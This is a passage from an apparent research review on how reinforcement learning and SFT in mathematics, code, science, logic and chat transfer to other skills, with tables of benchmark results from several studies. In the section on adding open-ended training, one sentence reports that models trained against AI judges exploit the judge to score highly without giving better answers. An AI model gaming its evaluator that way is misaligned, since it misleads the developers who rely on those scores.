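In a second pair of models, SFT again damaged other skills, even though the training data covered more subjects. Huan and colleagues made an SFT counterpart to the reinforcement-learning version of General-Reasoner, from the same base model and 232,000 examples. The SFT version scored higher on AIME 2024 (35.0% against 24.4%) but lower on science (43.9% against 56.1%), code (19.7% against 32.9%) and following instructions (31.7% against 72.0%).

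### Gains that almost any training produces

If training on mathematics improves science and code, training on other domains might also improve mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, science, mixed puzzles, or "knights and knaves" (logic problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth).

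Scores on MATH-500 rose by 25.7 points after training on mathematics, 24.2 after knights and knaves, 20.8 after science and 18.2 after the puzzles. So most of the gain in mathematics did not depend on practising mathematics. But the model became good at knights and knaves only when it trained on them, scoring 97.7%, against 26 to 33% after the other kinds of training.

A raw model's gain in the targeted skill seems to come partly from learning the task itself and partly from learning habits that almost any of these tasks would teach, such as reasoning before answering, finishing within the length limit and putting the answer in the right place. A spillover ratio measured on a raw model counts the effect of these habits as spillover, although a model that has already learned them has little left to gain from them.

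In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and an instruction-tuned one, on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. One test used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. The base model scored 0.27% before training, 21.5% after training on mathematics, 31.2% after code and 30.7% after knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. The instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% before any of this training. Code training had apparently raised the base model to about the level that ordinary instruction tuning gives, without teaching it much about solving zebra puzzles.

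Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern using *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers. They trained each copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one family of problems and tested it on others. Of the 16 results they list, 13 are gains. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry scores from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra scores to 45.6%.

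The results on games cast doubt on Stojanovski and colleagues' view that these results are strong evidence of reasoning skills that transfer between domains. In a separate test, a model trained on games went from 0% to only 3.3% on a game it had not practised. A model that learned so little about games in general seems unlikely to have picked up a skill from them that nearly doubles its algebra score. The training gave a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting, and rewards jumped early as the models learned the format. At least part of the gain in algebra probably came from learning the format too. Scores fell in only three cases, by a small amount (0.8 to 2.3 points), on abstract visual puzzles and on games.

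Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried harder to rule this out. They assembled problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code does without running it). They trained raw Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each domain. They used the same prompt in every run and trained until scores levelled off, so that every model had time to learn the basic format.

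Cheng and colleagues found that models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and table problems mainly after training on the same kind of problem. Training on other domains also raised scores on easier tests, such as MATH-500 and simple programming, much more than on harder programming tests and competition mathematics.

Their procedure may overstate the transfer somewhat. They tested each run on 13 tasks every ten steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average across all of them. If a model improved outside its training domain at first and then lost those gains, the reported score would come from before the loss. Hu and colleagues instead reported scores from the end of a fixed run.

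Part of the contrast with logic may also come from answer format. Cheng and colleagues tested three released 7-billion-parameter models, trained mostly on mathematics and science, on their own version of the zebra puzzles. All three scored 1% or less, even with partial credit for each correct part of the solution. Filling in the grid at random should score higher. In the test by Li and colleagues, the raw 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% on such puzzles after training on mathematics.

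### Losses from narrow or difficult data

Training on one domain sometimes caused large losses in another. When Li and colleagues trained the raw model only on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, its score on that game rose from 1.1% to 76.6%, but its HumanEval score fell from 70.1% to 23.8%. When they trained it on a broader set of mathematics problems instead, its HumanEval score rose to 82.0%, but its score on MBPP, the other programming test, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Whether mathematics training helped or hurt coding therefore depended on both the training problems and the coding test.

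Countdown training hurt the instruction-tuned version much less, lowering its HumanEval score from 82.9% to 79.9%. Perhaps the raw model's tendency to write code in a usable form was weak and easily lost.

Training on harder problems can do similar damage. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on competition mathematics (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval (73.1% against 82.3%) and slightly lower on one of two tests with tables. Its HumanEval accuracy collapsed partway through training. A developer who optimizes a training set for one skill may therefore unintentionally reduce the benefit to other skills, or even make them worse.

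Adding other subjects usually protects against such losses. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on all six domains together matched or beat training on each one separately, with 3,000 examples per domain in both cases. Li and colleagues found that training on mathematics and code gave a coding average of 75.1%, compared with 74.0% for code alone. But training on mathematics and puzzles lowered the raw model's coding average from 67.5% to 44.9%, a worse result than either kind of data gave alone. Adding code to that mixture prevented the collapse. Variety seems to help most when the training data includes the skill at risk.

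### The order of training

Developers often train on one domain after another, and the order can matter as much as the choice of domains. After Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on science, it scored 38.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. When they then trained it on mathematics, its score fell to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a score of 40.8%.

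| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |

Simple forgetting would explain why later training in mathematics lowered the science score, but not why the model did worse in mathematics when it was trained on mathematics last than when it was trained on it first. Early science training seems to have made the later mathematics training less effective.

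The pattern held when Yang and colleagues added a third domain. They tried all six orders of mathematics, science and puzzles, and all six orders of mathematics, science and logic. Science accuracy ended between 35.9 and 39.4% in the six sequences with mathematics before science, and between 26.3 and 32.4% in the six with mathematics after science. The ranges for mathematics accuracy don't overlap either (80.5 to 84.0%, and 77.0 to 79.7%). Because all twelve sequences fit the pattern, it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

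Other pairs interfered less. Training on logic or puzzles after science lowered science scores by less than a point. Science training lowered logic accuracy from 88.1% to 83.0% when it came after logic training and to 80.5% when it came before. The worst sequence of three, science then mathematics then logic, averaged 56.3% across the three domains. The best sequence, logic then mathematics then science, averaged 70.0%. Training on a mix of all three from the start averaged 71.9%, with logic at 95.4%.

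It is less clear what the model lost. GPQA questions have four options, so 25.4% is about what guessing would give. The raw model had scored only about 10%, which suggests that many of its answers were in the wrong form. The science problems in training were all multiple-choice, but the mathematics problems were not. Later mathematics training may have undone the model's habit of picking an option, its ability to reason about science, or both. Yang and colleagues say they did not separate these causes.

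Either way, a skill that a developer trains early can weaken during later stages. If a lab trained a model to forecast well and then trained it heavily on mathematics and code, the lab would have to check afterwards whether the model still forecast well. Mixing some forecasting into the later stages would be a sensible precaution.

### Why the results disagree

Answer format has been tested most directly. A template is the text around a question that specifies how a model should lay out its reasoning and answer. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of their model on knights and knaves puzzles with one template, then tested the same weights with that template and two others. The model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the training template, 1.8% with the template Qwen models normally use, and 3.2% with a plain one.

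Changing the template can also make a loss disappear. After training on knights and knaves, the raw version seemed to get worse at programming, with its MBPP score falling from 64.8% to 51.8%. With Qwen's usual template, the trained model scored 64.4%. Its HumanEval score rose from 60.4% to 63.8% but stayed below the original 70.1%, so format explains only part of that drop. Testing with one template wouldn't show whether a lower score came from the format or from a loss of skill.

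Li and colleagues also directly tested the effect of the starting model. Code training lowered the raw version's score on MATH-500 from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the instruction-tuned version's score from 69.0% to 72.0%. When they examined the raw version's answers, they found that the rigid form of the coding data had made them inconsistent, so the scorer often couldn't extract the answer. The starting model therefore matters partly because it determines how much of the answer format the model can still learn or lose.

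This probably explains much of the difference between the two main mathematics experiments. Huan and colleagues started from a raw model with a lot to gain from any reasoning practice. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned long reasoning from R1, and found little positive spillover on average. Frontier models have had extensive post-training, so adding training in forecasting or error-finding is more like Hu and colleagues' experiment, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants narrow gains. But the comparison is loose, because the two experiments also differ in model size, data and amount of training.

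Longer training clearly widened the gap in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, but the extra out-of-domain loss was only about one point. The loss can be much larger when the training data is narrow. When Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on logic-grid puzzles with a fixed layout, its score on the Countdown game first rose and then fell, ending at 2.5% compared with 24.4% before training. Whether transfer appeared positive or negative therefore depended on when the model was tested.

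Hu and colleagues suggest that gains carry over between tasks with similar reasoning. To support this, they had one language model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each reasoning step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared how common each kind of step was across subjects. The difference was smallest between mathematics and code (0.18 on their scale), larger between mathematics and knowledge questions (0.29), and largest between code and knowledge questions (0.69).

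This fits the finding that training on mathematics helps with code more than with knowledge questions. But the measure gives the same distance from mathematics to code as from code to mathematics, so it can't explain why training on mathematics improved coding in their experiment while training on code made performance in mathematics worse. Similar reasoning may matter, but something else must determine the direction of the effect. The measure also doesn't account for the gains in algebra from playing games.

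Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference between domains. Pretraining data contains far more mathematics, code and science than logic-grid puzzles. If reinforcement learning mainly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, then training on almost any domain could bring out hidden ability in mathematics, but the model would have little hidden ability in logic-grid puzzles.

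Their evidence for this comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains beat the raw model when each had few attempts, but the raw model caught up at 64 attempts per problem. The raw model could already solve those problems but did so less often. On zebra puzzles the trained model stayed ahead, which suggests it had learned something new. The 32-billion-parameter version stayed ahead on both, so the pattern isn't universal, and the results also changed with how randomly the models chose their words.

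Stojanovski and colleagues compared model families by training a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on the same generated mathematics tasks. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama rose from 45.1% to 46.2%, a gain within the margin of error. The difference could come from pretraining or from post-training, since both models had already learned to follow instructions. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, however, a Llama model gained more from mathematics training than the Qwen-based one did.

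None of these teams varied only the pretraining data, so the idea remains a plausible guess. Cheng and colleagues found that within mathematics and code, scores on harder tests improved less from training in other domains. A simpler explanation, then, is that scores on logic, simulation and table tests may have improved little because those tests were hard for the model, regardless of its pretraining data.

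Model size explains less of the disagreement, at least over the range these experiments cover. Cheng and colleagues got very similar patterns with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues compared some released models in several sizes and saw no clear sign that larger ones transfer more, although the larger versions sometimes had a different kind of base model. The training experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters and only tasks that end with a single answer, so their results may not carry over to much larger models or to agents that use tools over many steps.

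## Experiments that compare checkable tasks with open-ended judgment

Safety-relevant skills that have no answer key, such as judging whether a critique is fair, will probably need a reward model, so it matters how far gains from training with one spread. Ordinary comparisons of mathematics training and chat training can't isolate the effect of the reward model, because the two usually differ in both the prompts and how the answers are scored. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the scoring separately in *Where and What to Reward?*

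### Varying the prompts and the reward

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on 5,000 prompts each, with nearly identical settings. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO compares each attempt's score with the score a second network predicted for it.

The prompts came from three pools: competition mathematics, questions with reference answers from many fields (mostly science and engineering), and ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had no access to the reference answers.

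| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 805 requests on which an AI judge prefers the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for response length.

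Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500 and HumanEval, but mathematics training fell far short of chat training on open-ended quality. Chat training achieved 93% of mathematics training's gain on MATH500, while mathematics training achieved only 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval. These percentages are more informative than the spillover ratio, which is misleading for comparing the two directions. Mathematics training gained 25.6 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on MATH500, a ratio of 3.1, while the ratio from chat to mathematics was only 0.13. The ratio for mathematics training was higher only because the base model started near the bottom of the AlpacaEval scale and had more room to improve.

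Chat training scored lower than mathematics training with a verifier on some other tests, with 11.7% compared with 14.3% on competition mathematics and 56.4% compared with 61.1% on simple Python programs. When Yin and colleagues repeated one of their runs with a different random seed, most scores moved by about two points or less, so the 0.6-point difference on MATH500 is noise, but the 4.7-point difference on Python programs probably isn't.

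The chat training included some practice at technical questions. An AI labeller classified 4.4% of the prompts as mathematics and statistics and 24% as technology and computing. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also have been able to detect sound reasoning without an answer key, so it could probably distinguish good technical answers from bad ones.

The choice of prompts had a larger effect on open-ended quality than the choice of reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval when training used the multi-field questions, but only 4.4 when it used mathematics prompts. With the reward model, the score rose from 34.3 on mathematics prompts to 47.8 on multi-field questions, 54.0 on an even mix of mathematics and chat, and 61.2 on chat alone. Yin and colleagues conclude that open-ended gains require a reward model. They could not train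 on chat prompts with a verifier, because most chat requests have no answer to verify, so their conclusion rests on the other prompts. The scores do show that a reward model adds little when training uses only mathematics prompts.

### Whether the model reasons better

In earlier experiments on raw models, researchers often mistook a change in answer format for a gain in skill, so Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH500 by cause. The base model made reasoning errors on 26.6% of the problems and format errors (correct reasoning but a badly laid-out answer) on 1.8%. After chat training, reasoning errors fell to 20.0% and format errors to 0.8%. Most of the gain in mathematics therefore came from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting.

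However, the category of reasoning errors also includes responses that repeated themselves endlessly or only restated the problem. A model that stops doing this will make fewer "reasoning errors" without reasoning any better. The base model did have trouble finishing its responses. On Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended requests, 25.6% of them hit the length limit, compared with 1.4% after chat training.

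The error analysis doesn't cover code, where format probably matters more. The model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 7.3% on HumanEval after one pass through the data, far below the base model, but reached 82.9% by the end of training. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how fast each run learned the response format. They also repeated part of the study on the raw 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training. The smaller model scored 58.5%, but the larger one is unlikely to have been less capable at programming. Chat training raised the larger model's score to 90.2%.

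The gains were much smaller when training started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. Chat training raised MATH500 from 43.6% to 47.2% and HumanEval from 54.9% to 56.7%. Mathematics training with a verifier did about as well on both, but raised AlpacaEval only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. The asymmetry between the two kinds of training remained, but most of the spillover disappeared. Much of the spillover in the raw model may therefore have been elicitation, meaning that training brought out ability the model already had.

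### The amount of training and the reward model

Most of the spillover came early. Yin and colleagues trained on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts.

| Chat prompts | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 76.4 | 83.5 | 34.8 |
| 3,000 | 78.6 | 80.5 | 46.4 |
| 5,000 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first 1,000 prompts added 4.8 points in mathematics and 25 in code. The next 4,000 added another 26.4 points on AlpacaEval, but only 2.8 in mathematics and none in code. Larger sets also meant more training steps, so either could be the cause. If judgment training behaves the same way, a short run would mostly produce general improvement and a longer one would be more selective, which would favor a differential effect.

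Smaller reward models worked nearly as well. Chat training with reward models of 3 or 4 billion parameters, instead of 8 billion, reached 78.6% and 80.0% on MATH500 and about 54% on AlpacaEval. All three reward models came from one family and were trained on the same preference data, so these results are weak evidence about reward models in general. When Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tried a weaker reward model from a different source, the average chat score fell from 35.4 to 14.8.

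### Other teams' results

In four other studies, open-ended training usually did less for mathematics and code. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts with the same reward model as Yin and colleagues. Bhaskar and colleagues used about 7,000 chat prompts. In *Omni-Thinker* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on creative writing with an AI judge. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes larger reasoning models that had already had extensive SFT before a reward-model stage. The table gives the changes in points after open-ended training. The studies used different benchmarks, so only the rough sizes of the changes are comparable.

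| Study | Starting model | Open-ended | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, raw | +56.9 | +7.6 | +23.8 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | +14.3 | +3.6 | +1.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, raw | +25.7 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | +3.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, answering directly | +19.9 | +5.8 | not tested |
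| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, reasoning first | +22.6 | +0.6 | not tested |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | +4.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 8B reasoning model | +18.2 | +3.5 | +10.6 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 14B reasoning model | +19.2 | +0.7 | +9.2 |

In five of the nine rows, the mathematics score changed by less than a point. The result for the raw Qwen2.5-7B conflicts most directly with Yin and colleagues, because it was trained with the same reward model and improved a lot in open-ended quality. It started at 76.0% on HumanEval, so it could evidently already produce code in a usable form.

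Jiang and colleagues also ran a control that Yin and colleagues don't report, training a raw 3-billion-parameter model with a random number as the reward. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 54.0% to 59.7%, compared with 59.6% when trained with the reward model. A random reward carries no information about which answers are good, so at least for this model, the gain in mathematics can't be credited to information from the reward model. The random reward barely improved open-ended quality.

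The evidence for the asymmetry is stronger in one direction than in the other. Bhaskar and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone slightly lowered AlpacaEval scores, from 26.8% to 25.3% for the model that answers directly and from 29.7% to 28.5% for the one that reasons first. Li, Zhou and colleagues found no change in writing after mathematics training. Both teams started from models that could already hold a conversation, which suggests that the 25.6 points in the main experiment came mostly from a raw model learning to give a complete answer.

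Transfer from chat training to mathematics is less reliable. For the Llama model that answers directly, chat training produced 68% of the gain that mathematics training produced on MATH500, but for the model that reasons first, as frontier models do, it produced only 10%. The asymmetry between the two directions also nearly disappeared in one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for covering the key points of a reference response and matching its style. This open-ended training produced 64% of the available gain in mathematics, and mathematics training produced 60% of the available open-ended gain.

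Some gains in mathematics also made up for losses earlier in training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% on MATH500 as released. When Bhaskar and colleagues prepared it for chat training with a round of SFT, the score dropped to 28.8%, or to 40.6% in the version that reasons before answering. Chat training then raised the two versions to 50.6% and 45.2%, gains of 21.8 and 4.6 points. Compared with the released model, the first version gained 5.4 points and the second gained nothing.

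*Nemotron-Cascade* is the best evidence that spillover can be large in heavily post-trained models. Its reward-model stage left out prompts on mathematics and competitive programming, yet scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, rose by about 10 points. Nvidia attributes the gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which lets the model finish within its token limit. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Nvidia tracked stage by stage, the amount of reasoning fell sharply as accuracy rose. The improvement helps users, but it needn't involve any new understanding of programming.

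Two of Nvidia's findings fit less well with those of Yin and colleagues. In early experiments, leaving mathematics prompts in the reward-model stage lowered the score on a 2025 mathematics competition by about 2%, and using a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave results about 3% worse on that competition than using a 72-billion-parameter one. A reward model may be good enough at judging ordinary mathematics but poor at judging very hard problems, where its errors do more damage.

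Open-ended training also made models worse at following exact constraints. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as "do not use commas", fell by 12 to 21 points in Nvidia's models and by 14 and 20 points in the Llama models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained. The scores fell because reward models apparently give little weight to such constraints.

### Adding open-ended training to what labs already do

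Labs already train heavily on mathematics and code, so the useful comparison is between a model with that training and the same model with open-ended training added. Yin and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a model on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model.

| Order of training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
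| Chat only | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Adding chat training after mathematics raised AlpacaEval by 18.9 points, MATH500 by 3.4 and HumanEval by 1.9. The spillover to mathematics was less than half of that in the raw model, and some of it may come from the extra training steps, since no run used those steps for more mathematics training. In the reverse order, later mathematics training lowered AlpacaEval by 9 points but did not lower Arena-Hard. So a skill trained early can erode, as it also did when mathematics followed science, but the evidence here is mixed.

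Training on mathematics and code does not seem to produce good open-ended answers, so targeted training has something to add, which is encouraging for someone who wants to train judgment first. The evidence for transfer in the other direction is weaker, but it is a reason for caution. Training judgment with a reward model may also improve mathematics and code, particularly if it teaches the model to answer more efficiently. Hu and colleagues' small gain in mathematics from training on knowledge questions points the same way, although it was within the noise.

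But a model can be good at chat without having good judgment. None of these studies trained on forecasting, error-finding or the evaluation of arguments, and an answer can score well with a judge without being right. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against AI judges can reach very high scores on Arena-Hard by exploiting the judge rather than by giving better answers.

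The models in the main experiment kept the same ranking when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, but the AlpacaEval scores fell to 21.9% for chat training and 8.9% for mathematics training, and the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. Bhaskar and colleagues added weak support from a blind human ranking of responses to only 50 prompts, in which their 8-billion-parameter chat-trained model beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 60% of the time.

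In nearly all of these tests, a model of 3 to 14 billion parameters gives a single response, which is very different from an agent doing AI research. The test closest to research work is SWE-bench Verified in *Nemotron-Cascade*, where models fix real bugs in existing software. The reward-model stage raised scores on it by 2.1 to 4.3 points.

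## Why gains carry over: evidence from gradients, outputs and internal representations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why training on one task changes a model's performance on another. The two tasks may need the same changes to the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning may disturb a model so little that its other skills survive. Or training may bring out ability the model already had, which improves its results on many tests at once. These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different expectations about spillover.

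### Shared update directions

Training adjusts a model's parameters, a long list of numbers θ, to lower a loss, which gets smaller as the model gets better at a task. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. To improve at task A, training takes a small step of size η against A's gradient:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_A$$

The effect on task B follows from approximating B's loss near θ by a straight line:

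$$L_B(\theta') \approx L_B(\theta) + g_B \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If it is positive, a step on A also lowers B's loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.01 and $g_A$ = (3, 1). If $g_B$ = (2, 1), the dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and B's loss falls by 0.07. If $g_B$ = (−2, 1), the dot product is −5, and B's loss rises by 0.05. The same step lowers A's own loss by 0.01 × (3² + 1²) = 0.10, so the spillover ratio, measured in loss, is 0.7 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors to get a cosine between −1 and 1, which is 0.99 in the first case and −0.71 in the second.

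The rule is symmetric, so at any given moment a step on A changes B's loss by as much as a step on B changes A's. The rule alone therefore can't explain why, in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, mathematics training helped with code while code training hurt mathematics. That difference could arise because the gradients change over a long run, or because benchmark scores don't always follow the loss.

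In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the rule to decide what a model should practise next. They used Cheng and colleagues' six domains, replacing only the science questions. They first measured transfer directly, by training on 1,000 questions from one domain at a time. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation (predicting what code does without running it) by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics, which was among the weakest sources of transfer overall.

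They then trained on all six domains, using questions from one domain at each step. They compressed each step's gradient into 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, and kept a running average for each domain. A domain got a high transfer score if its average had a high cosine similarity with those of the other five. To set the curriculum, they chose domains mostly by this score, with a smaller weight on learnability, which is highest when the model gets some answers right and others wrong. The extra calculation added less than 1% to training time. The table gives average accuracy across the six domains.

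| How training chose the next domain | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| At random | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the others | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Learnability only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Transfer score and learnability | 33.9 | 31.3 |

The curriculum beat the other methods by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Removing the transfer score from the method hurt accuracy sharply, while removing learnability hurt it only slightly. The gain was uneven across tasks. On the Qwen model, zebra puzzles alone account for about 0.8 of the 2.1-point gain over random choice, and scores on those puzzles varied a lot between random-choice runs (a standard deviation of 6.5 points). The curriculum ended up giving extra weight to tables and logic, but no baseline used a fixed mixture with the same extra weight, so it isn't clear how much continually measuring gradients adds.

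The cosines also fit some results badly. They were small, at most about 0.15 in either direction. Gradients from table tasks aligned with those from simulation, science and logic, as the direct measurements would suggest. But mathematics and code had negative cosines with nearly every other domain, and the most negative with each other. The curriculum therefore trained less on both, yet scores on most mathematics and code benchmarks were still slightly higher than with random choice. Yang, Liu and colleagues call this "capability-level spillover" that the gradient signal doesn't capture. Something other than momentary gradient alignment must therefore explain some of the gains.

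### Small drift

Reinforcement learning usually trains the model on its own attempts (on-policy), while SFT normally uses text from elsewhere. Suppose the model gives a word a 1% chance at some point in an answer. If an SFT example contains that word, training raises the word's score by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, almost the maximum. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the word only about once in a hundred attempts, so a reward rarely applies to it. Most updates shift probability between things the model was already fairly likely to write.

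Huan and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics and measured how much this changed the models' hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They reduced the hidden states to two main directions of variation and calculated how far the average position moved during training.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
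| SFT on long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT on direct answers | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

On mathematics and other reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning moved the representations about half as far as SFT on long reasoning did. On non-reasoning tasks, the two methods moved them almost equally far, although SFT did much more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions and spot made-up content. The distance evidently does not reflect whatever caused that damage.

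The difference between reinforcement learning and SFT is clearer in the models' outputs. KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token predictions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The divergence between the base model and the trained model was 0.084 on mathematics problems and 0.019 on instruction-following prompts after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 after SFT on direct answers. Huan and colleagues also checked where each token that a trained model wrote ranked among the base model's possible next tokens. Its rank had moved by an average of 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after SFT on direct answers.

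However, the SFT runs used a much higher learning rate, which would cause more drift under any method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers some independent support. In its experiments, SFT lowered scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

Small drift can explain why reinforcement learning does little damage to other skills, but it doesn't limit how much those skills might gain. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The base model's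 answers became nearly twice as long, because each inserted token affected everything it wrote afterwards.

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. This opening contains no mathematics, so it could plausibly help in other subjects, although Zhang and colleagues tested it only on mathematics. Later insertions mattered more, and simple rules for adding words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

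### Existing ability or new ability

If one word can recover a third of the gain, the base model must already have had some of the ability. To find out how much, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

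$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A hypothetical test has two problems, each of which the base model solves in 5% of attempts. After training, the model solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 45% and the base model's is 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the base model's expected score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%, while the trained model can't score above 50%. Training has made the model much better in ordinary use but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

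Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, code and visual reasoning, trained models scored higher than their base models at small *k*, but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not give it new ones. SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the score at every *k*.

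The main objection was that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was correct too, and found the trained models ahead at every *k*. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues had read the solutions to the 25 hardest school problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same crossover in code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

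### Training with random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran a more extreme test of the idea of hidden ability by training models with rewards that carried little or no information. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
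| A chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

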